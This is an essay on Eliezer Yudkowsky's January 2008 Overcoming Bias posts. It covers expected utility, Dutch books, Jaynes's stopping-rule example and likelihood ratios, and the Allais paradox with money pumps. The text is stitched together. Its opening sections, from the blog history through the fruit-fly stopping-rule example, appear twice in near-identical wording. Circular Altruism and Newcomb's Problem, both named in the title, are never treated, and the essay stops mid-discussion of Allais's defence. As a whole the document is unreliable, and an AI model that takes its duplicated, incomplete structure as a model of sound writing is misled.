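# Overcoming Bias in January 2008: the Allais Paradox, Circular Altruism and Newcomb's Problem

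## The blog, the January posts and the claim that probability is a law

In January 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence researcher, wrote a series of posts about what makes a belief or choice rational. They appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about common errors of judgement and how to correct them. Yudkowsky argued that probability theory and expected utility are laws, that inconsistent preferences lead to losses, that harms to many people add up, and that a rational agent should end up with the better outcome.

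Overcoming Bias began in November 2006. An announcement from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), lists the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as founders alongside Yudkowsky, and describes the blog as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A few dozen people wrote for the blog, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to its *About* page. Yudkowsky worked on the safety of advanced AI at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, he made less progress than he wanted and turned to teaching the reasoning skills that he thought such research needed.

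Yudkowsky published *Beautiful Probability* on 14 January 2008. Three posts on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, followed on 19, 20 and 21 January. *Against Discount Rates* also came out on the 21st, *Circular Altruism* on the 22nd, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* on the 28th, *Something to Protect* on the 30th and *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* on the 31st. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the seed material for a new community blog, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. Many of Yudkowsky's posts were later included in his edited collection *Rationality: A-Z*, which has *Beautiful Probability* in a sequence titled "Lawful Truth".

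### Expected utility, Dutch books and coherence

The posts use standard expected utility theory, in which a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers each. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Suppose a walker gives a dry walk without an umbrella a utility of 10, a soaking 0, and a walk with an umbrella 8 in any weather. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so the walker should take it. If the chance of rain is 10%, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 9, so the walker should leave it.

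A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together guarantee the agent a loss. For example, someone might think rain tomorrow is 60% likely and a dry day is 50% likely. They would then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.10, exactly one will pay, so they lose 10 cents whatever the weather.

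The bookmaker's trick supports a coherence argument, which says that an agent must follow certain rules of belief or choice or else be open to avoidable loss. Let the agent's price be p for the rain ticket and r for the dry one. If p + r is more than 1, the bookmaker sells the agent both tickets and the agent loses money. If it is less than 1, the agent loses money when the bookmaker buys both. The agent is safe only if p + r = 1, which is a rule of probability theory. (The money pump, which Yudkowsky used against the common choices in the Allais paradox, works with trades in place of bets.) The argument assumes that the agent will buy or sell at its stated prices with anyone. A person who refuses to bet avoids the 10-cent loss but still has inconsistent beliefs. Defenders usually answer that the real fault is putting two different prices on the same dollar, and that the sure loss only reveals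 it.

### Jaynes's two researchers

*Beautiful Probability* opens with a case from the physicist Jaynes (1990), who treated probability as an extension of logic. Two medical researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals, and neither would falsify data. One decided beforehand to stop after 100 patients. The other has staked a reputation on the treatment and decided beforehand to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%, however many patients that took. Both stop with the same result, 70 cures in 100 patients. The question is whether a reader should draw different conclusions from the two trials.

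Yudkowsky's answer is no. Let q be the chance that the treatment cures a patient, and treat the patients as independent. Any particular sequence of 70 cures and 30 failures then has probability q^70(1−q)^30. The chance of reporting "70 in 100" is that probability times the number of orders in which the results could have occurred. Every order counts for the researcher with the fixed plan, but fewer count for the persistent researcher, because some would have ended the trial before the hundredth patient. Neither count depends on q, because the persistent researcher decides whether to stop based on the results so far, and the same results lead to the same decision whether the treatment is good or useless.

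So the counts cancel in the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observed data are under one hypothesis, divided by how probable they are under another. For q = 0.7 against q = 0.5 it is

(0.7^70 × 0.3^30) / 0.5^100 ≈ 3,700.

A reader who gave cure rates of 70% and 50% even odds beforehand should now favour 70% by about 3,700 to 1. This slightly overstates the evidence for the treatment, because 70% is the rate that fits the data best. If the reader instead compares 50% with an even spread of belief across all possible cure rates, the data favour the spread by roughly 430 to 1. The data favour 70% over 60%, the rate the persistent researcher hoped to beat, by only about 9 to 1. These ratios are the same for both researchers.

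A significance test can give different results for the same data under different stopping plans. It relies on the p-value, which is the probability, if the hypothesis under test is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The p-value therefore depends on results that never happened, and the stopping plan determines which results those are. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, gives the example of an observer who catches nine white-eyed fruit flies and three red-eyed ones, and asks whether the two kinds are equally common. If the plan was to catch 12 flies, the p-value is about 0.07. If the plan was to continue until the third red-eyed fly, it is about 0.03. With the customary threshold of 0.05, the observer rejects equality only under the second plan. The likelihood is proportional to θ^9(1−θ)^3 under both plans, where θ is the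 share of white-eyed flies. Only the constant multiplier differs, at 220 under the first plan and 55 under the second.

### Laws and tools

Yudkowsky imagined a statistician who is untroubled by this because different tools have different strengths. Under the slogan "Think laws, not tools," he replied that probability theory is mathematics, and that two valid methods must reach the same answer, just as two ways of adding up the same numbers must. If two analyses find different evidence in the same data, at least one of them has discarded information or contains a mistake.

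Yudkowsky compared exact Bayesian calculation to the Carnot engine, an idealised engine that no real engine running between the same two heat reservoirs can beat for efficiency. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but thermodynamics still applies to cars because it limits their efficiency and explains their losses. In practical statistics, people often can't do the exact Bayesian calculation and have to approximate, but he held that an approximation works to the extent that it comes near the exact answer. Ordinary linear regression, for instance, matches a Bayesian calculation that assumes bell-shaped errors and starts with no preference among the possible coefficients. Regularised regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, matches one that starts from a bell-shaped prior.

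To explain why this particular calculation should be the ceiling, Yudkowsky pointed to Cox's theorem, named after the physicist Richard Cox. The theorem is said to show that any representation of uncertainty that obeys certain constraints must map onto probability theory. Roughly, the constraints are that a degree of belief is a single number, that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and on belief in B given A, that belief in "not A" depends only on belief in A, and that different routes to a conclusion give the same number. The usual rules for multiplying and adding probabilities then follow, up to a change of scale. Yudkowsky concluded that any method that satisfies the constraints is equivalent to probability theory, and that any non-Bayesian method must break at least one of them and so invite a Dutch book.

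This establishes less than the word "law" suggests. Someone who reports a chance of rain of "20 to 40%" has rejected the single-number constraint, and it would take a separate argument to show that this is a mistake. The theorem also doesn't fix the prior, meaning the probabilities that a person starts from, so two people can both obey it and still disagree about the treatment after the same 100 patients. The claim that nothing beats the exact calculation is limited too. Loredo (1990), in *From Laplace to Supernova SN 1987A*, published in the same conference volume as Jaynes's paper, claimed unique and optimal solutions for "well-posed" problems, but most of the difficulty in a real trial is getting to a well-posed problem.

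### When the stopping plan matters

Jaynes's case depends on its stipulations. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the proviso that the stopping rule must not depend on the unknown quantities the experiment is meant to measure. A researcher who stops or carries on because of encouraging results seen elsewhere breaks this proviso. The choice of plan can also reveal what the researcher believes. The statisticians James Berger and Robert Wolpert allowed that a Bayesian might suspect a researcher of choosing an odd stopping rule because the true effect is zero, and might shift the prior towards zero. Deborah Mayo and Michael Kruse, who reject the Bayesian view, replied that the Bayesian could as easily suspect the opposite, since a researcher may persist because they know the treatment works. Either way, the plan is extra data. As Fletcher notes, the principle that stopping rules are irrelevant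 never covered such cases, so they cannot settle whether it is right about the cases it does cover.

Readers raised a more practical worry about unpublished trials in the comments under *Beautiful Probability*. If persistent researchers publish only when they succeed, nobody hears of those who are still treating patients without success. A reader who picks a report out of such a literature should divide q^70(1−q)^30 by the chance that a trial gets published when the cure rate is q. That chance is close to 1 at 70% and much lower at 50%, so the correction lowers the 3,700. In reply to a commenter, Yudkowsky accepted the general point that a biased method of reporting changes the likelihood. The likelihood changes because trials are filtered before they reach the reader, so a single trial that would have been reported whatever its result needs no such correction.

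Mayo's objection applies even when nobody hides anything. She is a philosopher of statistics in the error-statistical tradition, which holds that data support a claim only if they come from a test that would probably have exposed the claim's errors. In 1959 the statistician Peter Armitage pointed out that a researcher who ignores stopping rules could, in some circumstances, guarantee a favoured conclusion by sampling until it appeared. With p-values, someone who tests after every observation and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one, even if there is no effect.

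Likelihood ratios are less vulnerable to this than one might expect. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain why with a betting game. If the true cure rate is 50%, the ratio for a fixed rival rate behaves like the capital of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays at fair odds. The gambler cannot make a profit on average by choosing when to quit. It follows that the chance of the ratio ever reaching 3,700, however long the trial runs, is at most 1 in 3,700. This guarantee requires the rival rate to be fixed in advance, so it does not cover the 3,700 above, which came from picking the best-fitting rate afterwards. The 430 averages over all rates with weights that do not depend on the data, so the bound of 1 in 430 holds for it.

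The guarantee has gaps, including one close to Jaynes's example. When the hypothesis under test is a range, such as "the cure rate is at most 60%", Chugg and colleagues find that the Bayes factor (the likelihood ratio averaged over a prior) keeps its meaning under any stopping plan but in general puts no bound on errors. Some formal rules for choosing priors also prescribe different priors for different stopping plans, which is a further problem for Bayesians who use them. Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove (2019), who defend ignoring the stopping rule, show that the Bayes factor wanders at random when a researcher compares "the effect is positive" with "the effect is negative" and the effect is exactly zero. A patient researcher can then keep collecting data until it supports whichever hypothesis they prefer.

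Low thresholds also allow many false rejections. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) cites the psychologist John Kruschke's simulations of 1,000 sequences of up to 1,500 fair coin flips. Stopping on a Bayes factor led to false rejections of fairness in just over 20% of the sequences. This is within the betting bound, under which a researcher who stops at 3 to 1 may be misled up to a third of the time.

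Fletcher makes the same point with a milder case than Armitage's. Suppose the share of white-eyed flies is either 50% or 60%, and the observer stops as soon as the data favour 60%, or after seven flies at the latest. If the truth is 50%, the observer ends up with evidence for 60% about 73% of the time. But that evidence never favours 60% by more than 1.2 to 1, and in the other 27% of cases the data favour the truth by at least 1.4 to 1. Mayo cares about how often the evidence misleads, while a Bayesian cares about how strong it is, and I doubt any calculation will change either's mind.

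## The blog, the January posts and the claim that probability is a law

In January 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence researcher, published a series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about common errors of judgement and how to correct them. The posts were about what makes a belief or a choice rational. Yudkowsky argued that probability theory and expected utility are laws, that inconsistent preferences lead to losses, that harms to many people add up, and that a rational agent should end up with the better outcome.

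Overcoming Bias began in November 2006. An announcement from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), lists the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky as founders, and describes the blog as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A few dozen people wrote for it, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, according to the blog's *About* page. Yudkowsky worked on the safety of advanced AI at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, he made less progress than he wanted and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought such research needed.

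Yudkowsky published *Beautiful Probability* on 14 January 2008. Three posts on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, followed on 19, 20 and 21 January, and *Against Discount Rates* also appeared on the 21st. He published *Circular Altruism* on the 22nd, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* on the 28th, *Something to Protect* on the 30th and *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* on the 31st. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the first material for a new community blog, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. Many of his posts were later included in Yudkowsky's *Rationality: A-Z*, an edited collection, where *Beautiful Probability* is in a sequence titled "Lawful Truth".

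### Expected utility, Dutch books and coherence

The posts use standard expected utility theory. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a walker assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 0 to a soaking, and 8 to a walk with an umbrella in any weather. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the chance of rain is 10%, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 9, so the walker should leave it.

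A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together guarantee it a loss. For example, someone might think rain tomorrow is 60% likely and a dry day 50% likely. They would then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.10, exactly one ticket pays, so they lose 10 cents whatever the weather.

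The bookmaker's trick supports a coherence argument, an argument that an agent must follow certain rules of belief or choice or be open to avoidable loss. Let the agent's price be p for the rain ticket and r for the dry one. If p + r is more than 1, the bookmaker sells the agent both tickets, and the agent loses money. If it is less than 1, the bookmaker buys both, and the agent loses again. The agent avoids a sure loss only if p + r = 1, which is a rule of probability theory. (The money pump, which Yudkowsky used in the Allais posts, works with trades instead of bets.) The argument assumes that the agent will buy or sell at its stated prices with anyone. A person who refuses to bet avoids losing the 10 cents but still has inconsistent beliefs. Defenders usually answer that the sure loss only reveals the real fault, which is that the agent has put two different prices on the same dollar.

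### Jaynes's two researchers

*Beautiful Probability* opens with a case from the physicist E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990). Two medical researchers test the same treatment in different hospitals, and neither would falsify data. One decided beforehand to stop after 100 patients. The other, whose reputation depends on the treatment, decided to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%, however many patients that took. Both stop after 100 patients, with 70 cured. Should a reader draw different conclusions from the two trials?

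Yudkowsky's answer is no, and a short calculation shows why. Let q be the chance that the treatment cures a patient, and assume the patients are independent. Each cure contributes a factor of q and each failure a factor of 1 − q, so any particular sequence of 70 cures and 30 failures has probability q^70(1−q)^30. The chance of reporting "70 in 100" is that probability times the number of orders in which the cures could have occurred. Under the fixed plan, every order counts. The persistent researcher has fewer possible orders, because some would have ended the trial before the hundredth patient. Neither number depends on q, since even the persistent researcher decides whether to continue based only on the results so far.

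So the counts cancel in the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observed data are under one hypothesis, divided by how probable they are under another. For q = 0.7 against q = 0.5 it is

(0.7^70 × 0.3^30) / 0.5^100 ≈ 3,700.

A reader who gave 70% and 50% even odds beforehand should now favour 70% by about 3,700 to 1. This overstates the case for the treatment, because 70% is the rate that fits the data best. If the reader spreads belief evenly over every cure rate, the data favour that spread over 50% by roughly 430 to 1. The data favour 70% over 60%, the rate the persistent researcher hoped to beat, by only about 9 to 1. These numbers are the same for both researchers.

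A significance test can separate them. It uses the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test is true. The p-value therefore depends on results that didn't happen, and the stopping plan determines which results those are. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher 2023) gives an example in which an observer catches nine white-eyed fruit flies and three red-eyed ones, and tests whether the two kinds are equally common. The p-value is about 0.07 if the observer planned to catch 12 flies, and about 0.03 if the plan was to stop at the third red-eyed fly. At the customary threshold of 0.05, the observer rejects equality only under the second plan. Yet the likelihood under both plans is proportional to θ^9(1−θ)^3, where θ is the share of white-eyed flies. The constant multiplying it is 220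 under the first plan and 55 under the second.

### Laws and tools

Yudkowsky imagined a statistician who is untroubled by this because different tools have different strengths. He replied with the slogan "Think laws, not tools." Probability theory is mathematics, he argued, so two valid derivations must reach the same answer, just as two ways of adding up the same numbers must. If two analyses find different evidence in the same data, at least one of them has discarded information or contains a mistake.

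Yudkowsky compared exact Bayesian calculation to the Carnot engine, an idealised engine that no real engine running between the same two heat reservoirs can beat for efficiency. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but thermodynamics still applies to cars because it sets the limit on their efficiency and explains their losses. Similarly, people doing practical statistics often can't carry out the exact Bayesian calculation and have to approximate, but he held that an approximation works to the extent that it comes near the exact answer. Ordinary linear regression, for instance, matches a Bayesian calculation that assumes bell-shaped errors and starts with no preference among the possible coefficients. Regularised regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, matches one that starts from a bell-shaped prior.

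Yudkowsky cited a theorem of the physicist Richard Cox to explain why no method could do better than the Bayesian calculation. On his reading, the theorem shows that any representation of uncertainty that obeys certain constraints must map onto probability theory. Roughly, the constraints are that a degree of belief is a single number, that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and on belief in B given A, that belief in "not A" depends only on belief in A, and that different routes to a conclusion give the same number. The usual rules for multiplying and adding probabilities then follow, up to a change of scale. Yudkowsky concluded that any method that isn't Bayesian must break one of these constraints and so be open to a Dutch book.

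This establishes less than the word "law" suggests. Someone who reports a chance of rain of "20 to 40%" has rejected the single-number constraint, and a critic needs a separate argument for why that is a mistake. The theorem also doesn't fix the prior, the probabilities a person starts from, so two people can both obey it and still disagree about the treatment after the same 100 patients. The claim that nothing beats the exact calculation has a similar limit. *From Laplace to Supernova SN 1987A* (Loredo, 1990), which appeared in the same conference volume as Jaynes's paper, claimed unique and optimal solutions for "well-posed" problems, but much of the difficulty in a real trial is getting to a well-posed problem.

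### When the stopping plan matters

Jaynes's case depends on the stipulation, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states outright, that the stopping rule must not depend on the unknown quantities under study. A researcher who stops or carries on because of encouraging results elsewhere breaks this condition. The choice of plan can also reveal what the researcher believes. The statisticians James Berger and Robert Wolpert allowed that a Bayesian might suspect a researcher of choosing an odd stopping rule because the true effect could be zero, and might shift the prior towards zero. Deborah Mayo and Michael Kruse, who reject the Bayesian view, replied that a Bayesian could just as easily suspect the opposite, since a researcher may persist because they know the treatment works. Either way, the plan becomes extra data. As Fletcher notes, the principle that stopping rules are irrelevant never covered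 such cases, so they don't answer objections to the cases it does cover.

Unpublished trials are a more practical worry, which readers raised in the comments under *Beautiful Probability*. If persistent researchers publish only when they succeed, nobody hears about the ones who haven't succeeded and are still treating patients. A reader who picks a report from such a literature should divide q^70(1−q)^30 by the chance that a trial is published when the cure rate is q. That chance is near certainty at 70% and much lower at 50%, so the correction reduces the likelihood ratio of 3,700. Replying to a commenter, Yudkowsky accepted the general point that a biased method of reporting changes the likelihood. The problem arises because publication filters which trials the reader sees, and Jaynes's example has no such filter.

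Mayo's own objection applies even when nobody hides anything. She is a philosopher of statistics in the error-statistical tradition, which holds that data support a claim only if they come from a test that would probably have exposed the claim's errors. In 1959 the statistician Peter Armitage pointed out that a researcher who ignores stopping rules could, in some circumstances, be sure of reaching a favoured conclusion by sampling for long enough. With p-values, someone who tests after every observation and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one, even if there is no effect.

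Likelihood ratios resist this better than one might expect. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain why with a betting game. If the true cure rate is 50%, the ratio for a fixed rival rate behaves like the capital of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays at fair odds. No choice of when to quit makes a fair game profitable on average, so the chance of the ratio ever reaching 3,700, however long the trial runs, is at most 1 in 3,700. This guarantee requires the researcher to fix the rival rate in advance. It does not cover the 3,700 above, which came from picking the best-fitting rate after seeing the data. The 430 comes from averaging over all rates with weights that do not depend on the data, so the bound of 1 in 430 holds for it.

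The guarantee has gaps, including one close to Jaynes's example. When the hypothesis under test is a range, such as "the cure rate is at most 60%", Chugg and colleagues find that the Bayes factor (a likelihood ratio averaged over priors) keeps its meaning under any stopping plan but does not, in general, put a bound on errors. A further problem is that some formal rules for choosing priors prescribe different priors for different stopping plans. Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove (2019), in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, defend ignoring the stopping rule, but they also show a case where doing so can mislead. If a researcher compares "the effect is positive" with "the effect is negative" when the effect is exactly zero, the Bayes factor fluctuates at random, and the researcher can keep collecting data until it favors whichever hypothesis they choose.

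Low thresholds also allow many false rejections. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) cites simulations by the psychologist John Kruschke of 1,000 sequences of up to 1,500 fair coin flips. Stopping on a Bayes factor led to a false rejection of fairness in just over 20% of the sequences. This is within the betting bound, under which a researcher who stops at 3 to 1 may be wrong up to a third of the time.

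Fletcher makes the point with a milder case than Armitage's. Suppose that the share of white-eyed flies is either 50% or 60%, and that the observer stops as soon as the data favour 60%, or after seven flies at the latest. If the truth is 50%, the observer ends up with evidence for 60% about 73% of the time, but that evidence is never stronger than 1.2 to 1. In the other 27% of cases, the data favour the truth by at least 1.4 to 1. Mayo cares about how often the observer is misled, while a Bayesian cares about how strong the misleading evidence is, and no further calculation will settle which of them is right.

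They differ less over planning experiments than over interpreting data already in hand. Backe (1999), in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments*, argued that Bayesians too have reason to reject some stopping rules before an experiment starts, because the experiment would be poor at distinguishing the hypotheses. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) openly opposes the Bayesians on data already in hand, arguing that a statistician who is confident of the stopping rule can use it to draw sharper inferences.

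An old example of John Pratt's, which Chugg and colleagues retell, supports the opposite view. An engineer measures some electron tubes with a voltmeter that reads only up to 10, and no reading reaches 10. A statistician says that the analysis must allow for the readings that the meter would have cut off. The engineer had a better meter ready in case a reading reached 10, so the original analysis stands. They then learn that the better meter was broken that day, and the statistician wants a new analysis, although the fault affected none of the readings.

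Berger and Wolpert turned this sort of discomfort into a coherence argument. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two stopping plans a researcher follows, and both plans can yield the same data. An agent whose estimate of the cure rate from those data depends on the plan does worse on average, whatever the true rate, than an agent who reports the midpoint of the two estimates under either plan, provided that the penalty grows with, say, the square of the error. Fletcher replies that the argument assumes that only the experiment actually performed matters, and that anyone who cares about reliability already rejects this, since the coin toss changes the reliability of the whole procedure. The reply is consistent, but it implies that a toss with no bearing on the treatment can change what 70 cures in 100 patients mean.

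## Consistent choice between gambles and over time

Yudkowsky's main example of people violating a rule of choice was a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In *The Allais Paradox*, Yudkowsky asked readers to choose between options 1A and 1B, and then between 2A and 2B.

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $24,000 | certain | $24,000 |
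| 1B | $27,000 | 33/34 | about $26,206 |
| 2A | $24,000 | 34% | $8,160 |
| 2B | $27,000 | 33% | $8,910 |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. But the second pair is the first pair with a 34% chance of getting to play, since 34% of 33/34 is 33%. Under the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory, anyone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a chance p of X (otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (otherwise Z). Here X is 1A, Y is 1B, Z is winning nothing and p is 0.34, so anyone who prefers 1A to 1B should also prefer 2A to 2B.

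The algebra is short. Let a be the utility of $24,000, b the utility of $27,000 and z the utility of winning nothing. Preferring 1A means

a > (33/34)b + (1/34)z.

Multiply both sides by 0.34:

0.34a > 0.33b + 0.01z.

Then add 0.66z to both sides:

0.34a + 0.66z > 0.33b + 0.67z.

The last line is a preference for 2A over 2B. The derivation works for any values of a, b and z, so the fact that people value each extra dollar less as they get richer can't explain the usual choices.

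Many readers thought Yudkowsky was calling 1A a mistake, and he corrected this in *Allais Malaise* (2008). Someone who needs $24,000 for a lifesaving operation should choose 1A and 2A, and someone with a million dollars in the bank should probably choose 1B and 2B. Both pairs are coherent. His objection was to preferring 1A in the first choice and 2B in the second. A consistent chooser prefers 1A and 2A if the gap in utility between nothing and $24,000 is more than 33 times the gap between $24,000 and $27,000, and prefers 1B and 2B if it is less.

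As practical advice, he suggested in *Zut Allais!* (2008) treating utility as the logarithm of total wealth, and choosing the A gambles if $24,000 would double one's assets. But under the logarithmic rule, a person with $24,000 should choose 1B, which has an expected gain of (33/34)·ln(51/24) ≈ 0.732, compared with ln 2 ≈ 0.693 from 1A. Only someone with less than about $550 should choose 1A under this rule.

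### How common the pattern is

Yudkowsky changed Allais's numbers to simplify the arithmetic, which also changed the type of problem. His version is a common-ratio problem, in which the second pair comes from multiplying both chances of winning by the same factor. Allais's original is a common-consequence problem. Its first pair offers a choice between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Both options contain an 89% chance of 100 million. The second pair replaces that with an 89% chance of nothing, which leaves a choice between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first pair and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. The independence axiom rules out both this pattern and the one in Yudkowsky's version.

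The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested both types in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, using hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds. In their common-consequence problem, 82% of 72 respondents preferred a sure 2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When they removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. In their common-ratio problem, 80% of 95 respondents preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When they divided both chances by four, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000.

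Later reviews found that both effects depend heavily on experimental design. The economists Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 common-consequence experiments in 2022 and published a similar review of the common-ratio effect in 2023. Both effects appear most reliably when the sums are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter states plain probabilities instead of describing a gamble in stages. Yudkowsky's version has all of these features.

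In 2024, Christina McGranaghan and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether these choices reflect people's preferences. The options in the second pair are closer in expected utility than those in the first, so people who choose with some random error will make more mistakes there. Someone who prefers both A gambles may therefore pick 1A and 2B fairly often by accident. When the researchers asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, the systematic preference disappeared. This affects estimates of how irrational people are, but not Yudkowsky's argument about anyone who does prefer 1A and 2B.

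### Two pennies

Yudkowsky showed how such a person could lose money by describing a money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it poorer for no gain. In his example, he rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, he looks at a switch at 12:05. If the switch is set to A, he pays the player $24,000. If it is set to B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays $27,000 unless it shows 34.

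The switch starts at A. Before noon the player effectively holds 2A, prefers 2B, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. The die comes up 12. The player now holds 1B, prefers 1A, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A, where it started. The player is now two cents poorer. If the die had shown more than 34, the player would have lost one penny and won nothing. In both cases, the player would have done better to leave the switch alone.

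The pump works because an outcome that is certain after the die roll was only probable before it. Yudkowsky argued that people give too much weight to the last step from 99% to 100%, and that anyone who does this will change their mind as events rule out some of the possibilities. A reader objected that Yudkowsky had earlier argued almost the opposite, since it takes far more evidence to move a belief from 99% towards certainty than from 48% to 49%. Yudkowsky replied that evidence should be measured in log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability for a claim to the probability against it), but that choices should use ordinary probability.

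In the first pair of gambles, choosing the riskier one trades a 1/34 chance of losing $24,000 for a 33/34 chance of an extra $3,000. In the second pair, it trades a 1% chance of losing $24,000 for a 33% chance of the extra $3,000. The ratio of the two chances is 1 to 33 in both pairs. Yudkowsky's illustration was slightly off. He imagined someone dying of thirst who would pay 15 cents more for a vending machine that is certain to work than for one that works 99% of the time, and claimed that the same person should pay 15 cents more for 75% than for 74%. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in the comments that the money is only useful to someone who survives, so giving up 15 cents loses less expected utility when survival is less likely.

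Some people accept the loss cheerfully. Yudkowsky quoted a transcript from an experiment with gamblers in Las Vegas. One gambler valued Bet A at 550 points and Bet B at 400 but preferred to play B. The experimenter sold him A for 550, swapped it for B, and bought B back for 401, which left the experimenter 149 points ahead. The gambler laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this. The experimenter could repeat the cycle for as long as the gambler agreed to it, whereas the Allais pump runs only once because the die roll can't be undone.

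### Regret, repetition and foresight

Several commenters replied that certainty has value in itself. Yudkowsky answered that utilities attach to outcomes, so a probability of 1 can't have a utility. This is right about the formalism, but a better version of the objection is that losing after turning down a sure $24,000 feels much worse than losing a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. If these are different outcomes, the $0 in 1B and the $0 in 2B have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears.

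However, someone who values money linearly would choose 1A only if the regret were as bad as losing another $75,000, since a 1/34 chance of it has to outweigh 1B's $2,206 advantage in expected value. Appealing to regret also risks explaining too much, because if every feeling about a choice counts as part of its outcome, no pattern of choices is ever inconsistent. Yudkowsky accepted that a person who cares most about feeling good about a decision should make whichever one feels good. But he thought this was a poor way to treat serious stakes, and asked readers whether they would sacrifice one life to throw the switch and another to throw it back if the dollars were replaced with 24,000 lives.

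Yudkowsky himself raised what he called by far the strongest argument he could think of for treating the Allais choices as reasonable. Someone who knows for certain that $24,000 will arrive in five years can borrow $18,000 today at 6% interest and be sure of repaying it, but someone with a 33/34 chance of $27,000 can't be sure of repaying the loan. Certainty therefore has a practical use, beyond how it feels, if the payoff is far enough away. The argument doesn't justify choosing 1A, the certain $24,000, when the money arrives in five minutes.

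Others objected that the choice happens only once, and that a person who faced it thousands of times would maximise expected winnings. But the algebra above doesn't depend on repetition, and a person can lose two pennies in a single round of the game.

The money pump is harder to defend against a player with foresight. One reader of *The Allais Paradox* said that they would never pay the first penny, because they knew they would move the switch back after the die roll. This player leaves the switch at A and loses no money, but gets 2A when they would rather have 2B. A small change to the game makes this preference lose them a penny. Suppose the switch starts at B and the player can move it to A for free after the die roll. The player expects to do this, so they will pay a penny beforehand to anyone who will glue the switch in place. They end up with 2B minus a penny, when they could have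 had 2B for nothing by leaving the switch alone.

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a player can avoid being pumped by making a plan and sticking to it. A "resolute" player sets the switch to B before noon and leaves it there, even though 1A looks better once the die has come up 12. Johan Gustafsson rejects this solution in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the fullest recent defence of the method. He agrees that simple pumps fail against players who look ahead, and builds others that work against them. He assumes that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. A resolute player violates this assumption by turning down, at 12:03, a sure $24,000 that they would take if there had been no earlier die roll.

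Someone who finds the Allais choices reasonable may well think that risks already survived should affect a choice. The money pump therefore moves the disagreement from the independence axiom to Gustafsson's assumption about time. Most people find that assumption easier to believe than the axiom, but it isn't a neutral starting point.

### Allais's own defence

Allais wanted to know how careful, well-informed people would choose between his gambles, and he treated their answers as evidence about what rationality requires, not as evidence that people are irrational. Philippe Mongin, a philosopher and economist, argued in a 2019 history of the paradox that later researchers turned this normative argument into an empirical one.

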